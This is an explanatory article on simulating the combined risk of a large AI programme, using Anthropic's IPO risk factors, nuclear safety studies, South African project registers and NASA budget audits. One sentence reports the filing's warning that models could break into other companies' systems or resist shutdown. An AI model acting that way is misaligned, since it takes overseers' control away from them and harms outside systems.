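# Simulating the Combined Risk of a Large AI Development Programme

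## The risks of an AI programme and what a total of them means

Risk aggregation means combining the separate risks of a company or a project into one estimate of how much could go wrong overall. In a large programme (a set of connected projects that one organisation runs towards one aim), analysts usually start with a risk register, a list of identified risks, each with a probability and a range of consequences. They commonly combine these risks by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random outcome for every risk, works out the combined loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is the total exposure, a probability distribution of the combined loss from all the modelled risks over a stated period.

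Building and releasing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a programme of this sort. It has been easier to study since October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages describe things that could go wrong. A prospectus describes risks in words, so a simulation couldn't use it as it stands, but it is a fair guide to what a risk register would have to include.

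The biggest sums are in Anthropic's contracts for computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion to the AI company SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts all such commitments at roughly $800 billion. Many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. Growth below plan could therefore strain the company's cash and push it towards default, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges in the filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Delay could start in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the advanced chips that the company depends on. A natural disaster, a trade restriction or tension with China could interrupt supply.

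Anthropic also warns that foreign states and insiders, including people who take a job there under a false identity, could steal its models and data. Customers have already misused its products. In September 2025, according to NDTV Profit, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets worldwide, with a limited number of successful intrusions. The models themselves could get into other companies' systems or resist being shut down, CBS News reports. The listed risks also include lawsuits over harm that the models cause and regulations that differ between countries. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes the breadth of the list, which also covers the Pentagon and the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

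Methods for totalling such a list are decades old. In 1964 the management consultant David Hertz published "Risk Analysis in Capital Investment" in the *Harvard Business Review*, which, according to Baker and Plant (2011), defined the field of modern risk analysis. Hertz wanted managers to give every factor in an investment a range with probabilities and let a computer combine the ranges, instead of calculating a single return from their best guesses. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission launched the Reactor Safety Study, which took a team of more than 50 three years, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. The team broke a reactor accident down into sequences of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each sequence, and combined these into a probability for a major accident. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final report in October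 1975, and outside reviewers soon criticised it for understating its own uncertainty, as the agency's historian describes in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) then gave a general definition of risk as a set of triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its likelihood and x the damage it does. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take the reactor study as an inspiration, but warn that nobody can yet specify and bound the ways frontier AI fails, as engineers can for a reactor.

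### Distributions, quantiles and two kinds of uncertainty

Take two entries from the register, a security breach and a delay of more than six months, and suppose that analysts put the breach at 10% for the coming year and the delay at 20%. (These figures, like the others below that name no source, are invented.) Each is a marginal distribution, the probability distribution of one risk taken alone. The marginals leave open how often breach and delay come together. For that the analysts need a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of outcomes. Here are two joint distributions with exactly the same marginals:

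| | Breach and delay | Breach only | Delay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach and delay have nothing to do with each other | 2% | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Every breach brings a delay | 10% | 0% | 10% | 80% |

A programme that can survive either event, but not both, is five times as likely to fail in the bottom row as in the top row. This difference cannot be worked out from the separate probabilities of the two events.

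Most registers also include quantities that can take many values, such as the cost of a training run. Points on the distribution of such a quantity are called quantiles. The P80 is the quantile that the quantity has an 80% chance of staying at or below, and the P95 is the same for 95%. If the P80 for the cost of a training run is $12 billion, the run has an 80% chance of costing $12 billion or less. The P80 doesn't show how far above $12 billion the cost could go in the other 20% of cases.

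Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a whole curve that plots each level of damage against the probability of at least that much damage. They insisted that no single number can stand for it. They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent, smaller loss. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 50% chance of losing $200 million both come to $100 million.

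Kaplan and Garrick then argued that one curve is not enough, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Doubt about the probabilities and other inputs is called knowledge uncertainty. Outcome uncertainty is the doubt about what will happen that would remain even if all the probabilities were known. For example, nobody can predict the next toss of a coin known to be fair, which is outcome uncertainty. If the coin may be bent and nobody has tossed it often enough to find out, there is knowledge uncertainty as well. Similarly, an analyst who knew that the yearly probability of a security breach was 5% would face only outcome uncertainty, but a real analyst may not know whether it is 1% or 20%. Evidence can narrow that range, but no amount of evidence about the rate settles whether a breach will happen this year. Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of curves, one for each level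 of confidence, so that a reader can see both kinds of uncertainty.

### Three totals that people confuse

"The total risk of the programme" can mean the money and time the developer could lose, the harm other people could suffer, or the probability of at least one catastrophe. A single decision can raise one of these and lower another. For example, a developer that delays a release by three months to improve its safeguards increases its own losses but, if the safeguards work, reduces the harm to everyone else.

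A prospectus describes what the developer's investors could lose. On AI safety, according to NDTV Profit's summary, Anthropic states that a failure to manage the risks could damage its brand, business and financial results. Such an account includes harm to outsiders only when it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer. The losses it counts are also limited, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. An accident that bankrupts the company therefore counts the same on this measure whether or not it also kills a million people.

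Harm to other people has no such limit, and it counts whether or not anybody sues. In the 2025 hacking campaign, for example, the damage to the targets counts as harm to others, and whatever Anthropic spent on investigating counts as the developer's loss. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The objection seems right about what a securities filing is for, so even a careful simulation built from one does not estimate the danger to the public.

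The probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. If a catastrophe is any event that kills at least 1,000 people, an event that kills 900 is not counted, and one that kills a billion counts the same as one that kills 1,000. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell allows risk to mean either the probability that a system fails in a given time frame or a probability distribution of the outcomes. A single probability is easier to set a limit on, but it is slightly awkward to compute, because adding the probabilities of the separate catastrophes double-counts any future in which two of them happen. With three possible catastrophes at 1%, 2% and 3%, the probability of at least one is between 3% (if the two rarer ones happen only when the most likely one does) and 6% (if no two ever happen together).

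### Units, period and boundary

Dollars, months and deaths can't be added together until an analyst sets exchange rates between them, and every exchange rate is open to dispute. One possible rate for delay can be taken from Anthropic's contracts. Once all the SpaceXAI capacity is running, which the company expects in December 2026, the fees come to about $3.1 billion a month. An analyst could price a month of delay at that figure, on the grounds that the company is paying for machines while releasing nothing new. The price would be too high if the machines served existing customers in the meantime, and too low if those customers left for a rival.

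Deaths are harder to include in the total. Governments often put a money value on a prevented death when they judge safety rules, and an analyst could do the same, using $10 million, for example. A disaster that kills 1,000 people would then add $10 billion to the total, as much as a little over three months of delay. Any single figure that covers both delays and deaths has to equate them somehow. Many people will find this equation absurd, and they may be right, but it is easier to dispute if the analyst states it.

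The alternative is to keep the kinds of damage on separate axes. Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk surface, whose height at a point (x, y) is the probability that one type of damage exceeds x and another exceeds y. Their example is a train that carries spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles, with the number of people exposed on one axis and the dose on the other. The probability is about 1 in 85,000 that at least one person receives at least the smallest dose in their table, and about 1 in 2.4 million that ten or more people receive at least a million times that dose. They accept that a formula can reduce such a surface to a single score, but warn that this loses a great deal of information.

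A total also needs to state the period it covers. A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year has about an 18% chance over ten years, if the yearly chance stays the same and the years are independent. One developer's annual figure and another's ten-year figure can therefore differ by a factor of about nine even when both developers estimate the same yearly risk.

The boundary defines which losses count and whose they are, and Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show how much this choice can change the result. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, but thezvi puts its cash flow for the same six months at plus $3.9 billion. thezvi traces about $72 billion of the loss to a change in the value of certain liabilities, chiefly notes that convert into shares, which become larger liabilities on paper as the company becomes more valuable. The half-year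 would therefore count as a large loss in a simulation of accounting losses, but not as a shortfall in a simulation of cash. An analyst also has to decide which harms to the public to include. Anthropic notes that other developers may not adopt safety measures like its own, so one question is whether its total should include damage from a rival's model rushed out in response to a Claude release. Jackson and colleagues include only catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and leave out job losses and algorithmic bias. Each loss inside the boundary should be counted once, but a breach that leads to a lawsuit tends to appear in a register twice, under security and under legal action.

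### Why the worst cases and the P80s do not simply add

Adding up the worst case of every risk gives the loss if they all happen in the same year, which may be very unlikely. Suppose six risks each have a 5% chance of their worst case in a given year. If the risks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of the others, the chance of all six worst cases in the same year is 1 in 64 million. A company that kept a reserve for that would have little money left for building models. But if a single event could set off all six, the probability could be as high as 5%, and the reserve would look sensible. Some worst cases also rule each other out. For example, if a court bars a model from release in March, customers cannot use it for a mass attack in June.

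The combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate worst cases, because some losses multiply. Suppose a training programme is planned to last 12 months at $3 billion a month, for a total of $36 billion. At worst, the monthly cost rises to $4 billion, which alone adds $12 billion, or the work takes 18 months, which alone adds $18 billion. These two overruns sum to $30 billion, but if both happen together, the programme costs $72 billion, an overrun of $36 billion.

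Adding P80s can overstate or understate the P80 of the total, even though it looks more moderate. Take six independent cost items, each following a bell curve with a mean of $10 billion and a P80 of about $11.7 billion. The six P80s add up to $70.1 billion, but the true P80 of the total is only $64.1 billion, because in most futures some items cost more than expected while others cost less. The sum of the P80s is the P98 of the total, so a manager who budgeted $70.1 billion to cover four futures in five would be covering 49 in 50.

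Six independent events of the kind that fills the rest of an AI developer's register might each have a 10% chance of costing $5 billion. The P80 of each is zero because each has a 90% chance of not happening, so the P80s add up to zero. Yet there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six happens, and the P80 of the total is $5 billion. Adding the P80s would therefore leave the programme with no reserve for these events. The sum of the P80s exactly equals the P80 of the total when all the risks rise and fall together, but few real registers come close to that. Averages always add, however the risks are connected. The six events cost $3 billion on average, although the programme would never pay exactly that amount because its losses come in multiples of $5 billion.

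Best estimates are no safer, because they are unlikely to all be right at once. *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments* (Engelhard and Anderson, 1983), which describes Hertz's method for the US Forest Service, gives the example of an investment that depends on six factors, where the best estimate of each has a 60% chance of being right. If the factors are independent, the chance that all six estimates are right is less than 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Errors can cancel, so the final figure may still be close. In the paper's worked example, a pine plantation, the most likely values gave a return of 5.1% a year. A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of values from the full ranges. The plantation returned at least 5.1% a year in 42.7% of them and lost money in about 5%.

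## How a simulation turns separate risks into one total

Simulating a risk register works much like the forestry calculation, with one addition. A plantation always has some yield and some timber price, but most of the entries in a register may never happen. Each run therefore has to settle whether a risk occurs as well as how much it costs. The computer follows these steps:

1. For each risk, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the risk's probability, the risk occurs in this run.
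2. For each risk that occurs, draw a cost from its distribution.
3. Add up the costs. The sum is one possible total for the programme.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the totals from smallest to largest and read off the quantiles. With 10,000 totals, the 8,000th is the estimate of the P80 and the 9,500th is the estimate of the P95.

A common way to draw a cost is to pick a second random number between 0 and 1 and look up the matching quantile of the risk's cost distribution. A draw of 0.8, for example, gives the P80 cost. Over many runs, costs then occur about as often as the analyst's distribution implies. The analyst estimates the chance of losing more than some amount by counting the runs whose total exceeds it and dividing by the number of runs.

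### A register of 20 risks

Take 20 independent risks, each with a 10% chance of costing $50 million. In one run the computer might draw numbers below 0.1 for two of them, which makes the total $100 million. In the next run none of them might occur. This register is simple enough to solve without a simulation, because the binomial formula gives the probability that exactly k of the 20 risks occur. It is C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k risks out of 20. A simulation with enough runs would come very close to these exact figures:

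| Risks that occur | Total loss | Probability | Probability of this total or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 1 | $50 million | 27.0% | 39.2% |
| 2 | $100 million | 28.5% | 67.7% |
| 3 | $150 million | 19.0% | 86.7% |
| 4 | $200 million | 9.0% | 95.7% |
| 5 | $250 million | 3.2% | 98.9% |
| 6 or more | $300 million or more | 1.1% | 100% |

The P80 is $150 million, the first total at which the last column reaches 80%, and the P95 is $200 million.

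Two formulas give the average of the total and its spread without any random draws. If X₁ to Xₙ are the losses from the separate risks and S is their sum, then

Mean(S) = Mean(X₁) + … + Mean(Xₙ)

Var(S) = Var(X₁) + … + Var(Xₙ) + 2 × (the sum of Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over all pairs of risks)

The variance, Var, is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two losses tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. Each of the 20 risks in the register costs $5 million on average, so the mean total is $100 million. Each has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 50² = 225 (in millions of dollars, squared). If the covariances are zero, the total variance is 20 × 225 = 4,500, and the standard deviation is about $67 million. Going from one risk to 20 multiplies the mean by 20 but the standard deviation by only about 4.5,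 because low losses on some risks partly offset high losses on others.

The covariance terms are easy to overlook, but their sum can exceed that of the individual variances. Twenty risks make 190 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the covariances would add 8,550 to the variance, almost twice what the risks contribute separately. The standard deviation would rise to $114 million, while the mean would stay at $100 million. A shared cause that raised the chance of all 20 risks would produce covariances of this kind.

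An analyst with the mean and the standard deviation might be tempted to skip the simulation and assume that the total follows a bell curve. For this register, the bell curve gives a loss of $300 million or more a chance of about 0.14%, an eighth of the true figure. It also gives a 7% chance that the loss is below zero. A simulation avoids this error because it builds the total up from the individual events and doesn't need to assume a shape for it. (It still needs a shape for the cost of each event, and costs with a fat tail, where extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve, are a harder case than fixed sums of $50 million.)

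### Sampling error and what more runs can fix

Simulated probabilities vary by luck, just as the share of heads varies in a series of coin tosses. Suppose that an event has probability p and the computer makes n independent runs. The event turns up np times on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). Dividing the second number by the first gives the relative error, the typical size of the mistake as a share of the true probability:

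relative error = √((1−p)/(np))

For the 1.1% chance of six or more risks in the register, 10,000 runs give a relative error of about 9%, which is good enough for most purposes. For a 1-in-10,000 event, the relative error is about 100%. The event occurs once on average in 10,000 runs, but there is a 37% chance that it never occurs, making the estimate zero, and a 26% chance that it occurs at least twice, making the estimate at least double the true probability. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 10% would take about a million runs.

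Catastrophes are the rare events that matter most in an AI programme, and a million runs may be too slow if each run uses a detailed model. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The computer draws from a distorted distribution in which the rare event is common. To correct for the distortion, it weights each run by the probability of that run's outcome under the true distribution divided by its probability under the distorted one.

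In the 20-risk register, for example, the chance that ten or more risks occur is about 7 in a million, and 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no such case. If the computer instead gives every risk a 50% chance of occurring, more than half of the runs have ten or more risks. A run with exactly ten gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)¹⁰ × (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 0.000037, and runs with more than ten get still smaller weights. Adding up the weights of all the runs with ten or more risks, and dividing by the total number of runs, gives an estimate with a relative error of about 2%. Ordinary sampling would need around 380 million runs to be as accurate. But a poor choice of distortion can make the error worse, so the analyst needs some idea of how the rare event happens.

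More runs, or better-chosen runs, reduce only sampling error. If the true chance of each risk in the register is 15% but the analysts wrote down 10%, the true chance of losing $300 million or more is 6.7%. Ten million runs would bring the estimate closer to 1.1%, about a sixth of the true figure. More runs also can't correct for a risk that nobody listed or a false claim of independence. A long simulation may even do some harm, because a figure with four stable digits looks better founded than one that varies between runs.

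### Eighty-six port and rail projects

Real registers are messier than the invented one, and few organisations publish what happens when they pool them. In *Using Risk Simulation to Reduce the Capital Cost Requirement for a Programme*, Joubert and Pretorius (2017) studied 86 registers, containing 1,063 risks in total, from a South African company that builds ports and railways. The company had previously added a flat 10% to the budget of any project under construction as contingency, the money set aside for risks. It then switched to simulating each project's register and adding the P80 instead. Joubert and Pretorius wanted to know how much less contingency the company would need if it simulated all the registers together.

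The company's staff put each one-off risk into one of five likelihood categories, from "rare" (counted as 1%) and "unlikely" (20%) up to "almost certain" (95%). These categories are coarse, so a risk with a true chance of 5% has to be entered as either 1% or 20%. Some risks, such as late deliveries, can happen more than once on the same project. For these, the computer drew the number of occurrences from a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of events whose only input is the average number.

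The cost of a risk was the length of the delay in weeks times a weekly cost, plus any extra capital spending. In one example, a risk idles 10% of a contractor who charges R150,000 a week (R is the South African rand) and 25% of another who charges R10,000, so each week of delay costs R17,500. The company's staff gave low, most likely and high values for both the delay and the capital spending. The model treated the low value as the 5th percentile and the high value as the 95th, so one draw in ten fell outside that range. When the high value was at least twice as far from the most likely value as the low one was, the model switched to a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail.

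After 5,000 runs for each group of projects, Joubert and Pretorius had these results:

| Projects | Sum of the separate P80s | P80 of the pooled simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 86 | R5,704 million | R5,255 million | −7.9% |
| 78 smaller projects | R939 million | R786 million | −16.3% |
| Eight large projects | R4,765 million | R4,519 million | −5.2% |

Pooling saved about R450 million. The saving was proportionally largest among the 78 smaller projects, where no single project matters much. But the eight large projects made up 84% of the summed P80s, so they largely determined the programme's result. The saving depends heavily on the chosen quantile. At the P90, Joubert and Pretorius put the excess from adding up separate figures at 25.1%, or just over R1.9 billion.

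Sampling error at the P80 is small. With 5,000 ordinary random runs, the estimate would typically land between the true P79.4 and the true P80.6. Dependence between risks is a much bigger worry. Joubert and Pretorius don't state whether they let any risks move together, but they very likely did not, because a follow-up on the same registers assumed that all the risks were independent. In that follow-up, *Using Monte Carlo Simulation to Quantify the Cost Impact of Systemic Risk*, which builds on the 2017 methods, Joubert and Snyman (2021) explain that correlations would have required a table of 1,063 rows by 1,063 columns, with more than 564,000 separate pairs.

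This assumption is hard to believe for some of the entries. Labour unrest appears 61 times in the combined register and crime 48 times. A national strike would stop work at many of the sites at once, but the simulation treats the 61 entries as unrelated. If the projects run into trouble together, pooling tends to save less. The 7.9% is therefore best read as what the company would save if the projects' risks were unrelated.

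Joubert and Snyman's own main result doesn't have this weakness, because it compares means, which false independence can't distort. They sorted the risks into 297 that were specific to one project and 766 that they called systemic, such as slow approvals, which came from the way the company planned and ran its projects. They ran the simulation with and without the systemic risks. Including them raised the mean contingency from R2,456 million to R4,558 million, or by 85.6%. (The abstract gives this as the rise in the P80, but the results section gives it for the mean.)

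Neither paper compares the simulated costs with the projects' actual costs. The inputs were the staff's predictions, so the R5,255 million could be far too low or too high for reasons unrelated to pooling. Joubert and Pretorius also recommend that the company take some rare, severe risks out of the individual budgets. The risk of a death on site, for example, is in nearly all the registers, and they would rather cover it from one central fund than provide for it dozens of times.

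### NASA's joint confidence level

NASA has required simulated totals for its large projects since 2009, and enough of these projects have finished for auditors to compare budgets with results. NASA uses the joint cost and schedule confidence level (JCL), the probability that a project meets both its cost target and its schedule target. A project with a 70% chance of meeting each target would have a 49% chance of meeting both if cost and schedule were independent, but the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 70% depending on how the two vary together.

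The risks are not independent, and NASA's method takes account of this. *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, describes how a project team starts with a schedule of all the remaining tasks that shows which tasks depend on others. The team attaches costs to the tasks and separates the costs that grow with time, such as labour, from those that don't, such as materials. It adds the risks from the risk register, each with a probability, an impact and the tasks it would affect. It also gives ranges for costs and durations, to allow for ordinary uncertainty in the plan, and values for the correlations between them. When a task runs late in the simulation, the tasks that depend on it start late and the project pays its staff for longer, so the delay also raises the cost.

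Each run produces one completion date and one total cost, which the software plots as a point. The JCL for a given budget and deadline is the share of points that fall within both. Many pairs of budget and deadline reach 70%, because a later deadline can make up for a smaller budget, or the reverse. These pairs form a curve on the plot, and managers choose a point on that curve.

Under the 2009 policy, NASA budgets a project at the 70% level and gives it at least enough money for the 50% level, although senior officials can approve exceptions. Headquarters keeps the difference and can move it to whichever project needs it. The calculation applies to projects with a life-cycle cost above $250 million and takes place before final design and construction begin. A later NASA directive added an update at the critical design review for projects that cost $1 billion or more.

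Holding money centrally follows the same logic as pooling the South African registers and has the same weakness. The inspector general's office noted that a programme with only one project can't draw on other projects' unspent money, and questioned whether the standard levels suit such programmes. An AI developer that spends most of its budget on one training run would be in a similar position. Even a large portfolio gives less protection when its projects run into trouble together. NASA cut its civil service staff by nearly 22% in 2025, and 25 of its 36 major projects have reported effects, according to *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

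#### The record up to 2015

By August 2015 NASA had calculated a JCL for 22 projects and launched ten of them. Four of the ten came in under budget, one met its budget and five went over, but only two by more than 10%. Together the ten cost $6.34 billion to develop, slightly less than the $6.38 billion budgeted. In the decade before the requirement, 17 of 20 large projects had gone over budget, and NASA OIG gives an average cost growth of 53%.

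This comparison overstates how much the JCL helped. Three of the ten projects had their budgets reset before or when NASA calculated the JCL, after much of the trouble was already known. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, finished 3% over its reset budget but 83% over the $969 million that NASA had set in 2006. Most of the ten were also smaller and simpler than the projects that followed them. The managers of MAVEN, a Mars orbiter that came in 17% under budget, credited stable leadership and mature technology rather than the JCL.

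Ten projects are also too few to show whether the 70% figures were accurate. Five of the ten stayed within budget, which is slightly worse than the policy aims for. But if every project really had a 70% chance of staying within budget, and the projects were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance that five or fewer would do so. The result could easily be bad luck.

The inputs provide clearer evidence. The inspector general's office examined nine projects in depth and found significant weaknesses in five. For the Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a satellite that measures carbon dioxide, managers left the launch rocket out of the first JCL, so no number of simulation runs could have shown the effect of a rocket failure. The original observatory had been lost in 2009 when the same type of rocket, the Taurus XL, failed. In 2011 another Taurus XL failed with a different satellite on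 board, and the project had to change rockets. Its life-cycle cost rose from about $350 million to $468 million, and its planned launch slipped by two years.

The team for ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice sheets, listed its risks properly but underestimated how hard the laser instrument would be to build. That contributed to the budget rising from about $860 million to $1.1 billion. On LADEE, a small lunar mission, team members were overconfident about their own parts of the work and reported too few risks. An outside estimate that drew on experience from earlier missions added $27 million and eight months.

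Some teams also worked backwards, starting from the cost they already had in mind and setting the confidence level to match it, instead of calculating what budget would give them 70% confidence. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing this because the software kept no record of changes to the inputs. The inspector general's office recommended adding a change log, but NASA did not agree and offered to work on other features instead.

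Much therefore depended on the independent experts who review each project, and their checks varied widely. One review chair told the auditors that the technical members had spent a "couple of hours" on a JCL model, while another spoke of several days. Specialists from NASA's Independent Program Assessment Office examined cost and schedule. In October 2015, less than a month after the audit came out, NASA dissolved that office and gave responsibility for the reviews to the parts of the agency that run the projects. NASA OIG's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025) found that this had left a gap in oversight and a potential conflict of interest. Nearly half of the respondents to its survey said some review roles were especially hard to fill, including those for cost and schedule experts.

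#### Audits of 2025 and 2026

Later audits cover more projects but don't isolate the effect of the JCL. Of 53 major projects that had completed development or reached its final phase since 2009, 30 (57%) kept their overruns below 15%, according to GAO's *NASA* (2025). If all 53 had started with an accurate 70% budget, about 37 or more would be expected to finish with no overrun. The shortfall can't all be blamed on the JCL, because the group probably includes projects that set their budgets before the requirement existed. Still, it gives little support to the idea that NASA's budgets are now sufficient as often as they should be.

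The overruns are also very unevenly spread. Three projects connected with Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, account for nearly $7 billion, almost half of the 53 projects' combined overruns. The 2026 review found that only three of the 18 projects then in development had new overruns in the previous year. These came to $501 million, and two Artemis projects accounted for 98% of that.

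Orion, the Artemis crew capsule, accounts for 73% of the accumulated overruns in NASA's 2026 portfolio. NASA set the capsule's budget in September 2015 after a JCL analysis and committed to a launch by April 2023. The capsule flew that mission in April 2026, three years late, and GAO puts its development overrun at about $3.5 billion on a baseline of $6.8 billion. One miss doesn't refute a 70% forecast, which allows for three misses in ten, but the 70% threshold doesn't limit how large those misses can be.

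## What independence claims and which totals it distorts

The figures for the 20-risk register rest on independence, and so, very probably, does the saving on the South African registers. Two events A and B are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. An earthquake that stops chip production in Taiwan and an American copyright ruling against an AI developer are probably close to independent, because news of the earthquake would give an analyst no reason to revise the estimated odds of the ruling.

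The risks in a register are independent only if the product rule holds for every pair, every group of three, and so on up to all of them together. An analyst who writes that 20 risks are independent is claiming that 1,048,555 separate equations hold.

### Near relatives of independence

Zero correlation is a much weaker claim than independence, because correlation only measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. *Measurement and Modelling of Dependencies in Economic Capital* (Shaw, Smith and Spivak, 2010), a discussion paper for British actuaries, gives the example of a number X that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. X and X² have zero correlation even though X completely determines X². Similarly, an AI developer could lose money both when demand falls short of plan, because it pays for idle computers, and when demand exceeds plan, because it has to buy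 extra capacity at short notice. If both cases are equally likely and equally expensive, demand and the resulting loss have zero correlation, although the loss depends entirely on demand.

Zero correlation between events implies independence when there are two of them, but not when there are three. Suppose two rival developers each have a 50% chance of releasing a model on time, independently of each other, and the third event is that exactly one of them does so and gets a head start. Each pair of these events is independent, but all three can never happen together, whereas independence of the whole group would give them a 1 in 8 chance. A correlation table containing only zeros therefore doesn't establish that the risks in a register are independent.

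Some risks are independent only once a shared cause is known, which is called conditional independence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model turns out to be far better at hacking than its developer expected. If it does, serious misuse by customers and a delay imposed by a regulator each have a 30% chance. Otherwise, each has a 5% chance. Suppose also that misuse and delay are independent once the model's ability is known. Each then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 2%, twice the 1% that the product rule gives. An analyst who doesn't know the model's ability but learns of serious misuse should raise the probability of a delay from 10% to 20%, because the misuse is evidence that the model is better at hacking than expected.

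Analysts can handle this by putting the shared cause in the model. *Adding correlation in aggregate calculations*, part of a guide by the risk-analysis software maker Vose Software, gives the example of a hospital forecasting its patient-days for surgery, maternity and chronic illness. The hospital doesn't know how many people it will serve because the boundaries of its area are changing. The model draws the population first and derives the number of patients in each group from it, so a large population raises all three together. This is harder when nobody has thought of the shared cause. Shaw and colleagues point out that two risks can depend on each other through an outside factor that the model leaves out.

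Even if the events are independent, the analysts' errors about their probabilities may not be. Suppose analysts think the yearly chance of a security breach is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and have the same doubt about serious misuse. Breach and misuse may have no common cause, but the analysts may have estimated both rates from the same reports on attackers. If those reports understate the attackers' skill, both rates are 19%; otherwise both are 1%. The chance of a breach and serious misuse in the same year is then 1.8%, compared with 1% if the two errors were unrelated. The arithmetic is the same as for a shared cause, but better evidence could remove this common factor because it lies in the analysts' knowledge.

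Uncertainty about a risk's yearly probability also makes its outcomes in different years correlated. A breach with a known 10% chance each year has a 65% chance of happening at least once in ten independent years. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% for all ten years, it still averages 10%, but the ten-year chance is only 49%.

### A shared cause in the 20-risk register

The register has 20 risks, each with a 10% chance of costing $50 million. Suppose now that in 15% of years something goes wrong that affects the whole programme, and every risk has a 40% chance in such a year. To keep each risk at 10% overall, its chance q in an ordinary year has to satisfy

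0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × q = 0.10

which gives q = 0.04/0.85, or about 4.7%. Within either kind of year the risks are independent, so the binomial formula still works if the analyst applies it twice and takes a weighted average:

P(k risks occur) = 0.15 × C(20, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(20−k) + 0.85 × C(20, k) × 0.047^k × 0.953^(20−k)

The variance in the number of risks that occur has two parts. The first is the average variance within each kind of year, which is 0.15 × 20 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 20 × 0.047 × 0.953, or about 1.48. The second comes from the difference between the average number in a bad year, eight, and in an ordinary year, 0.94. It is 0.15 × 0.85 × (8 − 0.94)², or about 6.35. The total is 7.84, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 risks, or $140 million at $50 million per risk. About four-fifths of the variance comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be.

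| | Independent risks | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $67 million | $140 million |
| P70 | $150 million | $100 million |
| P80 | $150 million | $150 million |
| P95 | $200 million | $450 million |
| Chance of six or more risks | 1.1% | 13.1% |
| Chance of at least one risk | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| Chance of all 20 | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1.6 in a billion |

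The shared cause makes large losses much more likely, but a manager who looked only at the mean and the P80 would miss this because neither changes. The P80 stays the same partly by luck. The chance of losing $100 million or less is now 79.5%, and at 80% the P80 would have fallen to $100 million. A reserve of $250 million would cover the losses in 98.9% of years if the risks were independent, but in only 86.9% with the shared cause. Nearly all the shortfalls would occur in bad years, when the average loss is $400 million.

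### How the direction of the error depends on the question

Assuming independence here would understate the spread of the total and its upper quantiles, but overstate some of the middle quantiles. At the 70% level, which NASA uses for its budgets, a manager who assumed independence would set aside $150 million when $100 million was enough. This happens because bad outcomes cluster in a few years, which leaves more of the other years nearly free of losses.

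The same clustering makes it less likely that at least one risk occurs. The chance that none occurs is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%, under independence, but 0.15 × 0.6²⁰ + 0.85 × 0.953²⁰, or 32.4%, with the shared cause. Assuming independence therefore overstates the probability of at least one catastrophe if the catastrophes share causes of this kind, which for a regulator is an error on the side of caution.

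Assuming independence can greatly understate the chance that everything goes wrong together. With the shared cause, the chance of all 20 risks occurring is still tiny, but it is about 165 billion times the figure under independence. The error is smaller with fewer events, but it can still matter. The shared cause raises the chance of three particular risks all occurring from 0.1% to nearly 1%. Analysts need to estimate the chance of several events occurring together when harm requires several safeguards to fail or an attacker to succeed at several steps.

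All this assumes that the shared cause pushes the risks in the same direction, but some causes raise one risk and lower another. For example, if a developer holds back a model, a delay is certain and customers cannot misuse that model. If delay and misuse each have a 10% chance and never happen together, the chance of at least one is 20%, slightly above the 19% under independence, and the chance of both is zero rather than 1%. Assuming independence then understates the chance of at least one and overstates the chance of both, the reverse of its errors when the risks rise together.

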